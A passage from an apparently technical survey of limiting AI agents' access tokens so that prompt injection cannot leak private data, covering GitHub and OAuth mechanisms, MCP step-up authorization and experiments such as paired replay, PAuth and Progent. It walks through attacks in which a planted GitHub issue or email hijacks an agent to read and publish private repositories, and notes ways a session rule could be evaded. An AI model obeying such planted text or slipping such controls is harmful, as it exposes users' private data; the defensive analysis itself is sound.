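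Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this by simulating a user with 50 repositories, 48 of them private. A planted issue makes the agent request read access to one private repository after another, and it gains access to eight before its allowance runs out. The agent publishes nothing, because a fixed rule forbids any session that has handled both untrusted text and private data from writing in public. In this simulation, the read allowance reduced the exposure and the rule prevented the theft, but the results only show how the model behaves with parameters the researchers chose.

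The boundary also has to be in place early enough. Dongol compares three agents that give up their ability to send messages at different points. The first gives it up after reading both an untrusted email and a secret, and can leak the secret. The second gives it up after reading the email but before reading the secret, and can still leak private data that was in its memory from the start. Only the third, which gives it up before reading the email, is secure against every model behavior that the proofs cover. The proofs apply to agents that fix their plan before they read anything untrusted. Assistants such as Cursor and Claude Desktop don't do this, so the proofs are only a guide here.

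A standing token does well on this point because its limits apply from the first call. But those limits don't remove what the agent has already read with another token. If the agent reads a private repository with one token and then, in the same conversation, goes through public issues with a second token limited to the public repository, each token looks safe by itself. The private text is still in the conversation, though, and the second token lets the agent write in public.

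### What narrower tokens would break

Dongol notes that a design that refuses every request leaks nothing, and that the proofs don't detect lost work, so whether the agent can still do its tasks must be checked separately. Each of the narrower tokens above would break some tasks that people have good reason to give an agent.

With read-only access to GitHub, the agent can summarize issues and explain code, but it can't push a fix, comment or open a pull request. The user of a coding agent would have to copy its work over by hand. Parkinson and colleagues describe one user making three requests. Summarizing the issues needs only read access, fixing a failing build needs write access, and the third request may concern another repository.

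A token limited to one repository is too narrow for some jobs. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* describes one workflow that checks each proposed change against shared libraries and configuration standards in other repositories, another that compares the code of two repositories, and a third that updates open pull requests in a repository other than its own. If the other repository is private, a token for the triggering repository alone can't do these jobs.

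In one of GitHub's examples, a workflow responds to a new issue in one of a product's repositories by creating a matching issue in a central tracking repository. This is less risky than it seems, because the workflow has to write to the tracker but not read it, and GitHub allows separate tokens for reading and writing. If the tracker is private, a hijacked agent could fill it with junk but couldn't use it to show an outsider anything. GitHub also allows a wildcard that lets the agent choose any target repository while it runs. Combined with a broad write token, the wildcard would let a hijacked agent post to any public repository the token covers.

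With Supabase in read-only mode, the developer in the demonstration could still have seen the latest ticket, which was all they had asked for, but the agent couldn't have replied to the customer. The mode also switches off 11 other tools, including the one for changing the structure of the database.

An agent whose role covers only the support tables can read and answer tickets, but it can't create or alter tables, which many Supabase users want it to do. It also can't repair a broken integration when that requires reading the table of keys. The role suits a support assistant but would be close to useless for someone building an application.

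Some legitimate tasks require the same actions as the leak. A company publishing part of a private project, for example, needs its agent to read private code and write it to a public repository. No token can allow this and also prevent the theft, because the service receives the same calls in both cases. The remaining option is to keep strangers' text away from the agent during that job, for example with the lockdown mode that GitHub added to its connector. Parkinson and colleagues' rule also blocks such work. They suggest that the owner approve each exception, or that a trusted step pass cleaned-up input to a separate session. Starting a new session isn't enough if it gets the same combination of access.

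Asking the user whenever the agent needs more access would make most of these tasks possible again, but it brings back the problem with approval dialogs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts may have deserved approval, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But a user who approves requests that often is unlikely to notice the one that a planted issue caused.

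### Are token permissions too rigid?

Invariant Labs considers token permissions too rigid and prefers a rule in its own product that limits the agent to one repository per session.

Within a session, that rule is as restrictive as a token for one repository, so the agent still can't check a change against a private shared library or compare two projects. But the user can switch to a different repository in the next session without a new token. The objection is therefore mainly to having one fixed limit for every task, and it gives no reason to prefer a broad token.

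An agent with a fine-grained token for a private project can still read a stranger's issue elsewhere on GitHub. The one-repository rule should prevent this.

The rule in Invariant's post also doesn't cover a search for all the user's repositories, because it compares the repositories named in two calls and such a search doesn't name one. Unless the full policy handles searches separately, a hijacked agent could list the nine private repositories from the example above and publish their names through the public one. The leak in the original attack included those names. With a token for the public repository alone, the search wouldn't have returned them.

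A token also helps against planted text partly because its permissions are fixed. The attacker wrote in the Pacman repository's issue that the author had no concerns about privacy, and the model accepted this. GitHub's servers don't read the issue when they check a token, so no wording in it can change what the token allows. Any control that widens access when the agent needs it has to determine whether the need came from the user or the attacker. The sign-in for GitHub's connector can already request another scope during a task, but its scopes cover kinds of access rather than individual repositories. A user who agrees to `repo` so that the agent can fix one private project gives it access to all nine.

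Tokens can sometimes be narrowed without breaking any task. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed. Most of those workflows presumably ran fixed steps, however, and it is easier to list the permissions a fixed script needs than those a general assistant will need next week. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that some agents, particularly those that operate a browser, a phone or a whole computer, don't suit fine-grained access control. It still concludes that least privilege is a necessary part of the defense, alongside measures that separate instructions from data.

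Invariant's complaint is strongest for people whose work changes from one request to the next. If the owner of the ten repositories works on all of them in a month and keeps one token for everything, that token has to cover all ten, just as the full-account token did. The owner could instead create ten tokens with one repository each, well below GitHub's limit of 50. This would protect the private repositories while the agent reads public issues, provided that the owner loads only one token at a time and starts a new conversation when switching tokens. If all ten tokens are available in the same conversation, the agent can reach the same repositories as with the single broad token.

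## How would a token for a single task work, and who decides what it covers?

Creating ten tokens by hand and loading the right one each time is tedious, but software could do this. When the user starts a task, it would request a token that covers only what the task needs and expires soon afterwards. GitHub already issues tokens that work this way, and two extensions to OAuth offer a similar method for other services. Setting the limits is harder, because whoever sets them has to know what the task needs without taking directions from the attacker.

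### GitHub's installation tokens

A GitHub App is a program registered with GitHub. An account's owner installs it, chooses which repositories it may access and approves its permissions. The app can then request installation access tokens, and GitHub lets it narrow each one. For a user who asks an agent to summarize the open issues in the public Pacman repository, the steps could be:

1. The user's request goes to an issuer, a program outside the model that holds the app's private key.
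2. The issuer uses the key to sign a short statement that identifies the app.
3. The issuer sends GitHub this statement, along with the repositories and permissions it wants.
4. GitHub checks that the owner gave the app both, then returns a token with its expiry time and a list of what it covers.
5. The issuer passes the token to the connector, which attaches it to the agent's calls.
6. The token expires after one hour.

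The request in step 3 would look like this:

```
POST /app/installations/INSTALLATION_ID/access_tokens

{
  "repositories": ["pacman"],
  "permissions": { "issues": "read" }
}
```

This token lets the agent read the issues. If an issue contains instructions to collect private files, GitHub won't return those files. The token also doesn't let the agent open a pull request, since a summary doesn't require one. The agent therefore can't read the private data or send it out through GitHub.

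Both fields in the request are optional. If the list of repositories is left out, the token covers every repository in the installation, and if the list of permissions is left out, it has all of the app's permissions. A developer who forgets either field may never notice, because the token still works. GitHub never grants the token more access than the owner gave the app at installation.

The agent must not have access to the private key, because a hijacked agent that can run commands could use it to request a token for the whole installation.

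### The same request in OAuth

GitHub's request format works only with GitHub. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a more general one, published as the standard RFC 9396. It adds a field to OAuth requests that describes the access in detail, where a scope only names a kind of action. One of their examples is permission to transfer 45 euros to a particular merchant. If a code host supported the standard, a request to read Pacman's issues might contain this:

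```
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "repository_access",
    "identifier": "owner/pacman",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "datatypes": ["issues"]
  }
]
```

The type in this example is made up, because each service defines its own. The authorization server asks the user to approve these details, so the consent page can show a request for access to just one repository's issues, whereas GitHub's `repo` scope would cover every private repository.

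An entry grants every combination of the values it lists. Suppose an agent should read code and write comments on issues. A single entry that lists the actions `read` and `write` and the data types `code` and `issues` would also let the agent change the code. The developer needs two entries, one for reading code and another for writing to issues.

A single approval from the user could supply narrow tokens for many tasks. In a banking example, the user lets an application see accounts, balances and transactions and make a payment, and the application then requests a token that can only list the accounts. The original approval stays in force, so the software that holds it can also request the broad token again. The agent therefore must not be able to control that software.

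A general-purpose assistant would struggle to use this format, because authorization servers must reject any request that doesn't match the service's own types. The draft standard *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) notes that RFC 9396 doesn't define how services should describe those types, so developers have to learn them by separate arrangement. The draft would have services publish these descriptions, and it would add a standard error for requests that lack enough detail.

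*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade one token for another. In an example that closely matches a connector's position, a server receives a request with the user's token and needs to call a second service. It sends the token to the authorization server, proves its own identity and names the second service. The authorization server returns a new token for that service that lasts one minute. MCP forbids a connector from forwarding the token it receives, so the connector could use this exchange to get a second one.

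The new token can name both the user and the agent acting for them. The service's log then shows which requests came from an agent, which would help a company trace a leak like the one from Supabase. Naming the agent doesn't narrow the token, though, so the server still has to request narrower scopes. As with RFC 9396's values, each scope applies at every service in the request, so a request for reading and writing at two services allows writing at both.

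The exchange also leaves the original token valid. If the agent can reach both tokens, it can ignore the narrow one.

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, consider almost the same task, in which an agent has to summarize one engineering project's issues with a credential that can read many projects. They accept that both standards help if the authorization service knows the assignment and every service behind it can enforce the result. But neither standard specifies how the authorization service learns what the assignment is.

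### What does each property protect against?

A per-task token can be narrow, short-lived and bound to one sender. How much each property helps depends on whether the attacker has hijacked the agent or copied the token.

| Property | Hijacked agent | Thief with a copy of the token |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow reach | Limits what it can read and change | Limits what the thief can read and change |
| Short life | Does little during the task, but leaves no access for later tasks | Ends the thief's access when the token expires |
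| Binding to one sender | Does nothing, because its calls go through the rightful sender | Makes the copy useless without the sender's private key |

An agent that reads one file per second could read 3,600 files before a one-hour token expires and 60 before a one-minute token does. The Pacman attack needed only a handful. Expiry helps more between tasks, because an attacker who hijacks the agent on Tuesday can't use the access it had for Monday's work.

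Automatic renewal can remove that benefit. GitHub's development kits request a new installation token whenever the old one expires, and GitHub (2025) also advertises automatic renewal in its hosted connector. A thief who has only the token still loses access when it expires, but a hijacked agent keeps its access as long as something renews the token. To make the token last for only one task, the issuer has to stop renewing it when the task ends.

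DPoP (RFC 9449) binds a token to its sender. The client creates a pair of keys and sends the public one when it requests the token, and the authorization server ties the token to that key. For each call, the client uses its private key to sign a short proof that includes the address, the type of request and the time. The service rejects the call if the signature doesn't match the key tied to the token.

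The core authorization specification for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't list DPoP, token exchange or Rich Authorization Requests among its standards, and MCP clients send bearer tokens, though optional extensions offer other mechanisms. A developer who controls both the agent and the service can still add all three, but a connector that has to work with any company's assistant can't count on them.

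### Who sets the limits?

An administrator can write a template in advance, such as one that lets an issue-summarizing agent read the issues in one repository. Planted text can't change the template, and nobody has to approve anything while the agent works. This suits automated workflows especially well. In GitLost, no user typed a request, and the only description of that day's job was the stranger's issue, which was not a safe basis for setting limits. The workflow's author could have set them beforehand.

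Templates work less well for a general assistant, because the administrator doesn't know what people will ask it to do. A template for a team's coding assistant will probably cover every repository the team uses, so its tokens would still be over-scoped, though they would expire sooner than a standing token.

Millstone and colleagues, who work for the data company Redpanda, propose two layers. The owner of the data sets the most that any agent may do, and a second policy for each agent can only reduce that. They enforce both in a proxy between the agent and the service, so the service doesn't need narrower tokens. They prove that the agent's policy can't expand the owner's, as long as the system identifies the agent correctly and every call goes through the proxy. The proof doesn't cover whether the owner chose a sensible limit. The second policy applies to an agent rather than a task, so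 an agent that works on ten projects needs a policy that allows all ten. Descope (2025), an identity vendor, describes an official MCP extension for companies that manage logins centrally. It gives the company's identity provider a role in setting limits.

The user knows the task and can set the token's limits before the agent reads anything, for instance by picking a repository from a menu. This requires one decision per task, while an approval dialog requires one per tool call. It's still a chore, and according to Beurer-Kellner, people already hand over broad tokens to avoid unlocking repositories one by one. Preselecting the current project in the menu would probably help, because the narrow choice would then take the least effort.

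A separate model could choose the token's limits if it reads only the user's request. From "summarize the open issues in the Pacman repository", it could produce the request body shown earlier. It never sees the issues, so planted text in them can't influence its choice. It can still set the wrong limits, because a request like "deal with the open issues" could mean replying to them, changing the code or both. An attacker's text can also reach the model if the user pastes a stranger's email into the request. In Sharma and colleagues' system, each service works out from the user's words which calls to expect, so the agent doesn't decide which calls are expected.

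The agent learns the most about what the task needs because it does the work, but Millstone and colleagues object that a successful injection can alter the judgment that is supposed to enforce the limits. Even without an attacker, many of the models that Yang and colleagues tested often chose more powerful tools than they needed. An agent can safely give up access, because a hijacked agent gains nothing by doing so. It could also safely choose its own limits before it reads any outside text, but it would then be doing the same job as the separate model.

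### Why must the limits come before the reading?

If the issuer asks the agent what access it needs after the agent has read the issues, a planted issue can determine what the token covers. The planted issue in the Pacman attack asked for a README section about the author based on the author's other repositories. A hijacked agent would correctly report that it needs to read those repositories and edit the README, and the issuer would grant a token that fits the attacker's task. If the issuer had set the limits before the agent read the issue, the agent would still have tried to read those repositories, but GitHub would have refused.

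Tightening the token's limits later does no harm, but widening them after the agent has read a stranger's text is dangerous because that text may be the reason for the change.

This rule has a drawback, because it sometimes becomes clear only partway through a task what access the agent needs. A stranger might report that the game crashes and blame a private graphics library that it depends on. If the report is true, the agent has to read the library to fix the bug. An attacker could make the same claim in a planted issue to get at the library's code, and the service would receive the same access request in both cases. Someone has to check whether the claim is plausible, and the user can judge that better than a model that has just read it.

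With fixed limits, the agent would stop and report that it needs the library. The user could then start a new task with access to the library, and describe the crash in their own words, which would keep the stranger's text out of the new conversation.

### What happens when the agent asks for more?

MCP's current specification takes a more flexible approach called step-up authorization. The connector tells the client at the start which scopes it needs. If a later call requires another scope, this happens:

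1. The connector refuses the call with the error `insufficient_scope` and lists the scopes the call requires.
2. The client adds these to all the scopes it has requested before.
3. The client asks the authorization server for a token with the combined set, normally with the user's approval.
4. The client tries the call again, and gives up after a few failures.

Step 2 prevents the client from losing permissions it still needs. The previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), advised the connector to include the existing scopes in its list, but the 2026 revision makes the client responsible for keeping them. The Agentic AI Foundation says this supports long-running work, in which an agent may need more privileges as it learns more.

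But the flow has no matching step that removes a scope when the agent has finished with it, so ordinary work can turn a narrow token into a standing one. A client might begin with permission to read issues, then gain permission to change code on Monday and publish releases on Tuesday. If the agent reads an issue containing planted instructions on Wednesday, it can use all three permissions without asking anyone.

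The token may be broad from the start. If the connector doesn't specify any scopes, the client requests every scope the connector lists as supported. That list should contain only the minimum for basic use, but the Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes publishing every possible scope there as a common mistake. The guidance also recommends that connectors ask for related scopes together to reduce the number of prompts, but warns against bundling unrelated ones. Bundling related scopes is a sensible compromise for users, but each bundle gives the agent access it hasn't needed yet.

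WunderGraph, which makes API management software, reported in April 2026 that most MCP clients, including Claude Code, couldn't yet get a broader token after such a refusal. One of its workarounds was to request all the required scopes at the start, which defeats the purpose of starting with a narrow token.

GitHub's hosted connector uses this approach for people who sign in through OAuth. GitHub's *PAT Scope Filtering* explains that the model sees all the tools from the start, whatever the user has granted so far.

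The Pacman attack might go as follows under this system. The user has granted access only to public information and asks the agent to address the open issues. The agent can read them without further scope, but when it tries to edit a file, the connector asks for `repo`, which the editing tools need. The user wants the bugs fixed and so has good reason to agree. However, GitHub's `repo` scope also gives access to all the user's private repositories, and the hijacked agent could then read them without another prompt. Nobody appears to have tested this sequence, but it follows from what the scopes allow.

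Still, these prompts should be much rarer than approval dialogs for individual tool calls, so users may give them more attention. A prompt for full control of private repositories would look odd if the user had only wanted a summary. WorkOS, another identity vendor, notes that MCP's flow checks scopes but not how recently a person proved they were present. Stronger proof of presence would help against someone who had taken over the user's session, but it wouldn't help much here, because the user is present and doesn't know why the agent is requesting access.

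An installation token offers no such prompt, and GitHub refuses calls outside the token's limits. This is inconvenient when the issuer has granted too little access, but planted text can't trigger an approval request that a tired user might accept.

### One repository per session

Invariant Labs' rule takes its limit from the agent's first action. It compares pairs of calls in a session and blocks the later one if it names a different repository or owner. The first repository the agent touches therefore becomes the only one it can use. Applied to the 2025 attack, the published rule gives these results:

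| Call | Repository it names | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List the open issues | Pacman | Allowed, and the session is now limited to Pacman |
| Search for the user's other repositories | None | Allowed |
| Read a private repository's README | The private one | Blocked |
| Change the Pacman README | Pacman | Allowed |
| Open the pull request | Pacman | Allowed |

The salary and the relocation plan would have stayed private, though not necessarily the names of the private repositories.

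Suppose the owner changes the private graphics library and asks the agent to update the game to match. Reading the change ties the session to the library, so the rule blocks the agent from opening the game's code. If the agent starts with the game, the rule blocks the library instead. The owner would have to read the change in one session and describe it in another. A per-task token could cover both repositories, so the task would work. If the agent also read a planted issue during that task, it could publish the library's code, but it couldn't reach the owner's other private projects.

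The rule also depends on what led to the first call. In the attack, the user's request sent the agent to Pacman. If the agent had first read a planted email that directed it to a private repository, the rule would have limited the session to that repository. The agent couldn't have published the private repository's contents in a public one, but it might have emailed them to the attacker. A token issued before the agent reads the email doesn't have this weakness.

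Enforcing the rule also requires identifying which calls belong to the same session. Invariant's products can monitor the traffic between the agent and its connectors, but a connector alone has less information, because MCP no longer has sessions at the protocol level. A connector that needs to link several requests gives the agent an identifier, which the agent returns as an ordinary input. If a connector enforced the rule this way, a hijacked agent might evade it by requesting a new identifier.

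### Which products issue such tokens today?

GitHub Actions comes closest to issuing a token for a single task among the products in these demonstrations. It creates a new token for each job, limits it to the workflow's repository, and lets it expire when the job ends. Agentic Workflows can now use this token in place of a personal one. The workflow's author sets the token's permissions in advance, so it's an example of an administrator's template. A credential that someone adds for a second private repository may well outlast the job.

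GitHub's hosted connector also issues short-lived credentials, but it ties them to the user's sign-in, and their limits stay the same from one task to the next. Developers who build their own agent on a GitHub App can request a narrow installation token for each task, but they have to write the code that issues it themselves.

Supabase has no documented equivalent for its official connector. Users create scoped tokens by hand, and the connector has no setting for Supabase's temporary database roles, which come closer to the access needed to handle the support ticket.

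## What have experiments with task-scoped permissions shown?

Few connectors issue a token for a single task, so the evidence about such limits comes mostly from simulations. Researchers build an imitation bank or mail service, plant instructions in its data and let an agent work in it. They count either the actions the agent requested or the actions the service carried out, and the two counts can be quite different.

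### A hijacked decision and an executed harm

Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarize a file called `report.txt`, and the file contains an instruction to delete it. If the model requests the deletion, the attacker has hijacked its decision, but whether the file is deleted still depends on the assistant's token. The service will delete the file if the token is broad enough to allow it, and will refuse if the token allows only reading.

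Tural Hagverdiyev, who gives this example in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, points out that a single attack success rate doesn't show why attacks failed. A low rate could mean that the model ignored the planted text, that the token blocked the request, or that the request failed for an unrelated reason. Someone choosing a defense needs to know which, because a better model would request the deletion less often, whereas a narrower token only changes whether the service carries it out.

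A model's output varies between runs, so running the agent once with each token isn't enough to compare them. The agent might ask to delete a file in the run with the broad token and only to read it in the run with the narrow one. The narrow token would then look better without having blocked anything. Hagverdiyev's solution, paired replay, takes one request from the model and submits it under every kind of authorization.

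### One request, four kinds of authorization

Each trial has five steps:

1. The model sees the user's task and the list of tools, and requests the file or message that the task concerns.
2. The service returns it, along with the planted text.
3. The model makes its next request, and the test software records the action, the resource and the arguments.
4. The software submits exactly this request under each kind of authorization. It resets the service before each attempt, so an earlier deletion can't affect a later result.
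5. If the service refuses, the model sees the refusal and gets one more turn.

The four kinds of authorization are:

- a broad bearer token with no limit on actions or resources;
- a scoped token that lists the permitted actions and resources, such as reading `report.txt`;
- a scoped token that DPoP also binds to its sender;
- the same limits, checked by Open Policy Agent, a separate program that makes authorization decisions for other software.

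Hagverdiyev wrote 128 scenarios by hand, split evenly among files, calendars, mail and payments. The planted texts are meant to destroy or disclose data, cause an outside effect such as sending an email, or gain more authority. Five small open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters ran each scenario ten times, which gave 6,374 valid decisions made after the model had read the planted text.

| Model | Valid decisions | Requests outside the task | Executed under the broad token | Share of decisions executed as harm |
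|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 | 484 | 37.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 | 465 | 36.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 | 454 | 35.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 | 133 | 10.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 | 113 | 8.9% |
| All five | 6,374 | 2,054 | 1,649 | 25.9% |

Under all three narrower forms of authorization, the service executed none of the 2,054 requests.

Even with the broad token's full access, the service failed to carry out 405 of the requests. In one of these, Llama 3.1 requested a calendar under a name that didn't exist. Counting every refusal under the scoped token as a prevented harm would therefore overstate its benefit by about a quarter. Gemma made more requests outside its task than Llama 3.1 did, but fewer of them worked.

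In one scenario, the user wanted a summary of `inventory.csv`, and the planted text asked for `payroll.csv`. Gemma requested the payroll file. A scope like `files:read` would have allowed this, since both requests were to read files. The scoped token blocked it because it named only the file the task needed.

### Why was the result zero?

The result was close to guaranteed. Hagverdiyev counts a harm when the model makes a request that the task doesn't permit and the service executes it. With the scoped token, the service executes only requests that the task permits, so the count can rise above zero only if the software has a bug.

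Hagverdiyev writes that a result of zero is expected when a service correctly enforces a fixed limit. The experiment shows that the enforcement worked on thousands of requests that models produced. It doesn't show how often a busy developer would write the right limit, because a researcher wrote both the task and the limit and knew which requests the task permitted. That also explains why the service refused no legitimate request after the model had read the planted text.

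Sender binding and the external policy engine showed no gain over plain scoping because the scoped token had left nothing for them to prevent. In separate checks, the DPoP code handled all eight test cases correctly, including one in which a token was stolen without its private key. The policy engine had median response times of 14 to 24 milliseconds, compared with about 2 for the scoped token, though these figures come from a single local machine.

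Replaying one request did not give more precise estimates than running the agent separately for each token, though Hagverdiyev had hoped it would. When the scoped token's result is always zero, the difference between the two tokens' results equals the broad token's result, so there is no shared variation to cancel out.

After a refusal, most models carried on safely, at rates from 54% for Mistral with the plain scoped token to 100% for Qwen3. These rates count doing nothing as carrying on safely, and nobody checked whether the user got a correct summary.

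The study provides little evidence about stronger models. In a side experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3, which run on their companies' servers, made no out-of-scope requests in 253 and 234 valid decisions under attack, respectively, so the narrower tokens had no such requests to block. The planted texts were simple, and Hagverdiyev didn't strengthen them after they failed, so the result doesn't show that these models would resist an attacker who rewords the instruction until it works, as the GitLost researchers did.

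### AgentDojo as a shared test bed

Researchers often test such defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024 with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office services. Each test gives the agent a user's task and a set of tools that change the simulated data. The attacker's instructions are in the data the tools return. AgentDojo separately scores whether the agent finished the user's task, which researchers call utility, and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

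Hagverdiyev ran a small extension on six AgentDojo tasks with Llama 3.2 3B. The attack succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with the broad token and in none of 24 with the scoped one. However, the planted text reached the model in only 15 of the broad runs and 17 of the scoped ones. Under attack, the agent finished the user's task in 5 of 24 runs with the broad token and 6 of 24 with the scoped one. Without an attack, it finished the task in 9 of 24 runs with either token. The agent failed too often at its normal work for these runs to show whether the narrower token makes it less useful.

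Figures from different AgentDojo studies also can't be compared directly, because researchers adjust the benchmark. Hagverdiyev chose the six tasks and wrote the planted text for them. Another team dropped two attacks that only steer the agent towards a different hotel, and corrected the results of a third attack by hand because AgentDojo counted a blocked call as a success.

### Checking one bank transfer

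Hagverdiyev's scoped token can specify a file, but not a payment limit. Sharma and colleagues argue that even finer scopes would not solve this, because some values aren't known when the user approves the task. In their example, a user asks the agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. Rich Authorization Requests can specify an amount, but this amount isn't known until Citi reports the balance.

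In their system, PAuth, the user's request itself is the authorization, and each service works out which calls the request implies:

1. The user signs the text of the request, so the agent can't change it, and each bank receives a copy.
2. A language model at Chase translates the request into a short program. The model sees the request and the list of tools, but no outside content.
3. Ordinary software extracts the part of the program that determines the transfer. The researchers call this part a slice.
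4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in an envelope, a signed record of the value and how Citi produced it.
5. The agent asks Chase to pay Citi $300 and attaches the envelope.
6. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, and divides 1,200 by 4. The result matches the request, so Chase makes the payment.

In simplified form, Chase's slice looks like this:

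```
let balance = Citi.getBalance(my Citi account)
require balance > 1000
Chase.transfer(my Chase account, Citi, balance / 4)
```

If a hijacked agent asks Chase to pay $301, or to pay someone called John, the request doesn't match the slice, so Chase asks the user about that payment. The agent also can't invent a larger balance, because it can't forge Citi's signature.

To test PAuth, the researchers built a benchmark called AuthBench from AgentDojo's four services and a new set of shopping tasks. It has 100 ordinary tasks and 634 adversarial calls, which change an amount or recipient, use a tool the task doesn't need, or skip a condition. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks without asking the user anything and blocked all 634 calls. (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes a different benchmark with the same name, in which models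 write least-privilege permission sets.)

When PAuth "blocks" a call, it asks the user whether to allow it. The 634 blocked calls would have produced 634 questions, and the harm would still happen if a tired user said yes. These questions are better than most approval dialogs because they include the exact amount and recipient and appear only when something doesn't match. Asking about every call would produce far more questions, since 44 of the AuthBench tasks need at least three calls.

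The researchers also reworded tasks to make them precise. With the original wordings, PAuth accepted only 71 of the 100 tasks without a question. One original task asked the agent to update a rent payment without giving the new amount, and another told it to find a new colleague's details in a message. The reworded versions included the amount and the colleague's address. The score of 100 out of 100 therefore measures only how PAuth handles unambiguous requests.

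PAuth also moves some of the risk to the step where the request is reworded. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent look up missing details, add them to the request and highlight them for the user to confirm before signing. If the agent finds an email address in a file that an attacker has edited, the user has to notice that it is wrong. The researchers list a user who carefully reviews every task among PAuth's trust assumptions.

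Nobody has tested PAuth on the Pacman request to address the open issues, which would be a hard case. A language model writes the text of a bug fix, so GitHub couldn't predict it from the request, and PAuth asks the user about any value it can't predict. An agent fixing twenty bugs could bring back the stream of approval dialogs. But the request doesn't imply visiting a private repository, so an attempt to open one should produce a specific question that makes the user rather suspicious.

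The researchers made the adversarial calls by altering calls from a normal run, not by hijacking a model. If a slice is correct, the software will always reject calls that don't match it, so the step that could have failed was translating the English descriptions into slices. Two of the researchers read the slices for all 100 tasks and found them correct. The main runs used GPT-4.1, and three other models also made no errors on the subsets they were tested on. This is decent evidence that models can translate clear requests, but the researchers admit that the benchmark favors the system because most of its descriptions are clear and complete.

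PAuth also requires each service to run a language model and see the text of the user's request, which some users would rather keep private. For services that don't take part, the researchers propose a trusted proxy that checks calls before passing them on, though the ordinary OAuth tokens it holds would still be broad.

### Rules that can shrink but not grow

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, April 2025, revised May 2026) checks permissions between the agent and its tools instead of inside each service. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy listing which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. Ordinary software then blocks any call the policy doesn't allow.

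In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to do what an email from Alice says. The first policy lets the agent search only for that email. The email asks the agent to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's own Slack account, so the agent needs three more tools. When the agent later learns the user's Slack name, the policy can shrink to allow messages only to that name. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

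After a tool returns a result, the model may propose a new policy. Progent uses a solver, a program that decides whether logical statements can be true, to check whether the new policy allows any call that the current one doesn't. If so, the change needs approval; otherwise, Progent applies it at once. Planted text can mislead the model into proposing a broader policy, but the solver will still detect the extra calls.

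The solver can't judge whether the extra call is legitimate, so whoever approves the changes has to tell Alice's request from the planted one.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. The researchers report that the agent completed about as many of its users' tasks as it did without Progent, though with some other models it completed slightly fewer.

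These figures come from a setting in which Progent approves every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The researchers tried other settings on AgentDojo:

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defense | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no changes | 2.5% |
| Changes allowed, every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| Changes allowed, every expansion refused | Slightly below 1.0% |
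| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the protection comes from the first policy, which the model writes before it has read anything an attacker could control. This supports setting the limits before the agent reads outside text. The zero in the last row assumes a reviewer who always refuses an attacker's address, so a typical Progent user might not match it.

Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so a person would have had few requests to approve. But AgentDojo's tasks are short, and an agent that spends a week on a software project would probably need new permissions more often.

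Progent also stopped more attacks and let the agent complete more of its users' tasks than a simpler defense, in which a model picks the tools for a task but sets no limits on their arguments. An agent that has to email Alice needs the email tool, and without a limit on the recipient it can also email the attacker.

The attacks that still succeeded on Agent Security Bench mostly used tools whose names and descriptions were very similar to those of legitimate tools. The researchers doubt that a person could tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust. Planted texts that asked the policy writer to permit more tools raised the attacks' success rate only slightly, even with automatic approval.

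Progent doesn't narrow the access token. When it runs as a proxy, it also can't check the agent's built-in tools that bypass its connectors, so a coding agent that finds the token could still use the token's full access. The AgentDojo tests also allowed non-sensitive read-only tools for every task, so the protection came mainly from blocking actions rather than from keeping data out of the conversation.

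### What do the three results measure?

| | Paired replay | PAuth | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | The researcher, by hand | A model at each service, from the user's request | A model, from the user's request, with later changes |
| Source of the harmful requests | Five small models that had read planted text | Researchers who altered normal calls | Mainly a GPT-4o agent that had read planted text |
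| What happens to a forbidden call | The service refuses it | The service asks the user | Software in front of the tools refuses it |
| Main result | 0 of 2,054 requests executed, against 1,649 with a broad token | 634 of 634 adversarial calls blocked; 100 of 100 reworded tasks accepted | Attack success down from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% |

These numbers can't be used to rank the three systems. Progent's 1.0% includes the policy writer's mistakes, while Hagverdiyev's zero excludes such mistakes by design. The 1.0% is therefore more informative about limits that software sets, even though it looks like the worse result.

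None of the three covers harm done within the permitted limits. Progent excludes attacks that break none of its rules, such as persuading an agent to recommend one legitimate hotel over another. In an early pilot, Hagverdiyev saw an agent make the same legitimate payment twice under a scoped token, because a list of permitted actions doesn't limit how many times each may happen. PAuth can check an amount exactly but doesn't control what an agent says in its answer.

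None of the experiments gave a current frontier model real credentials for GitHub or a live database. None tested permission limits inferred by software for open-ended work, such as general coding assistance.

### Tests with stronger models

Millstone and colleagues tested some of the failures that can occur within permitted limits. In a benchmark of their proxy, four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini) worked with imitations of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow. They counted a failure if protected data entered the agent's conversation, if an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or if the agent completed a forbidden change.

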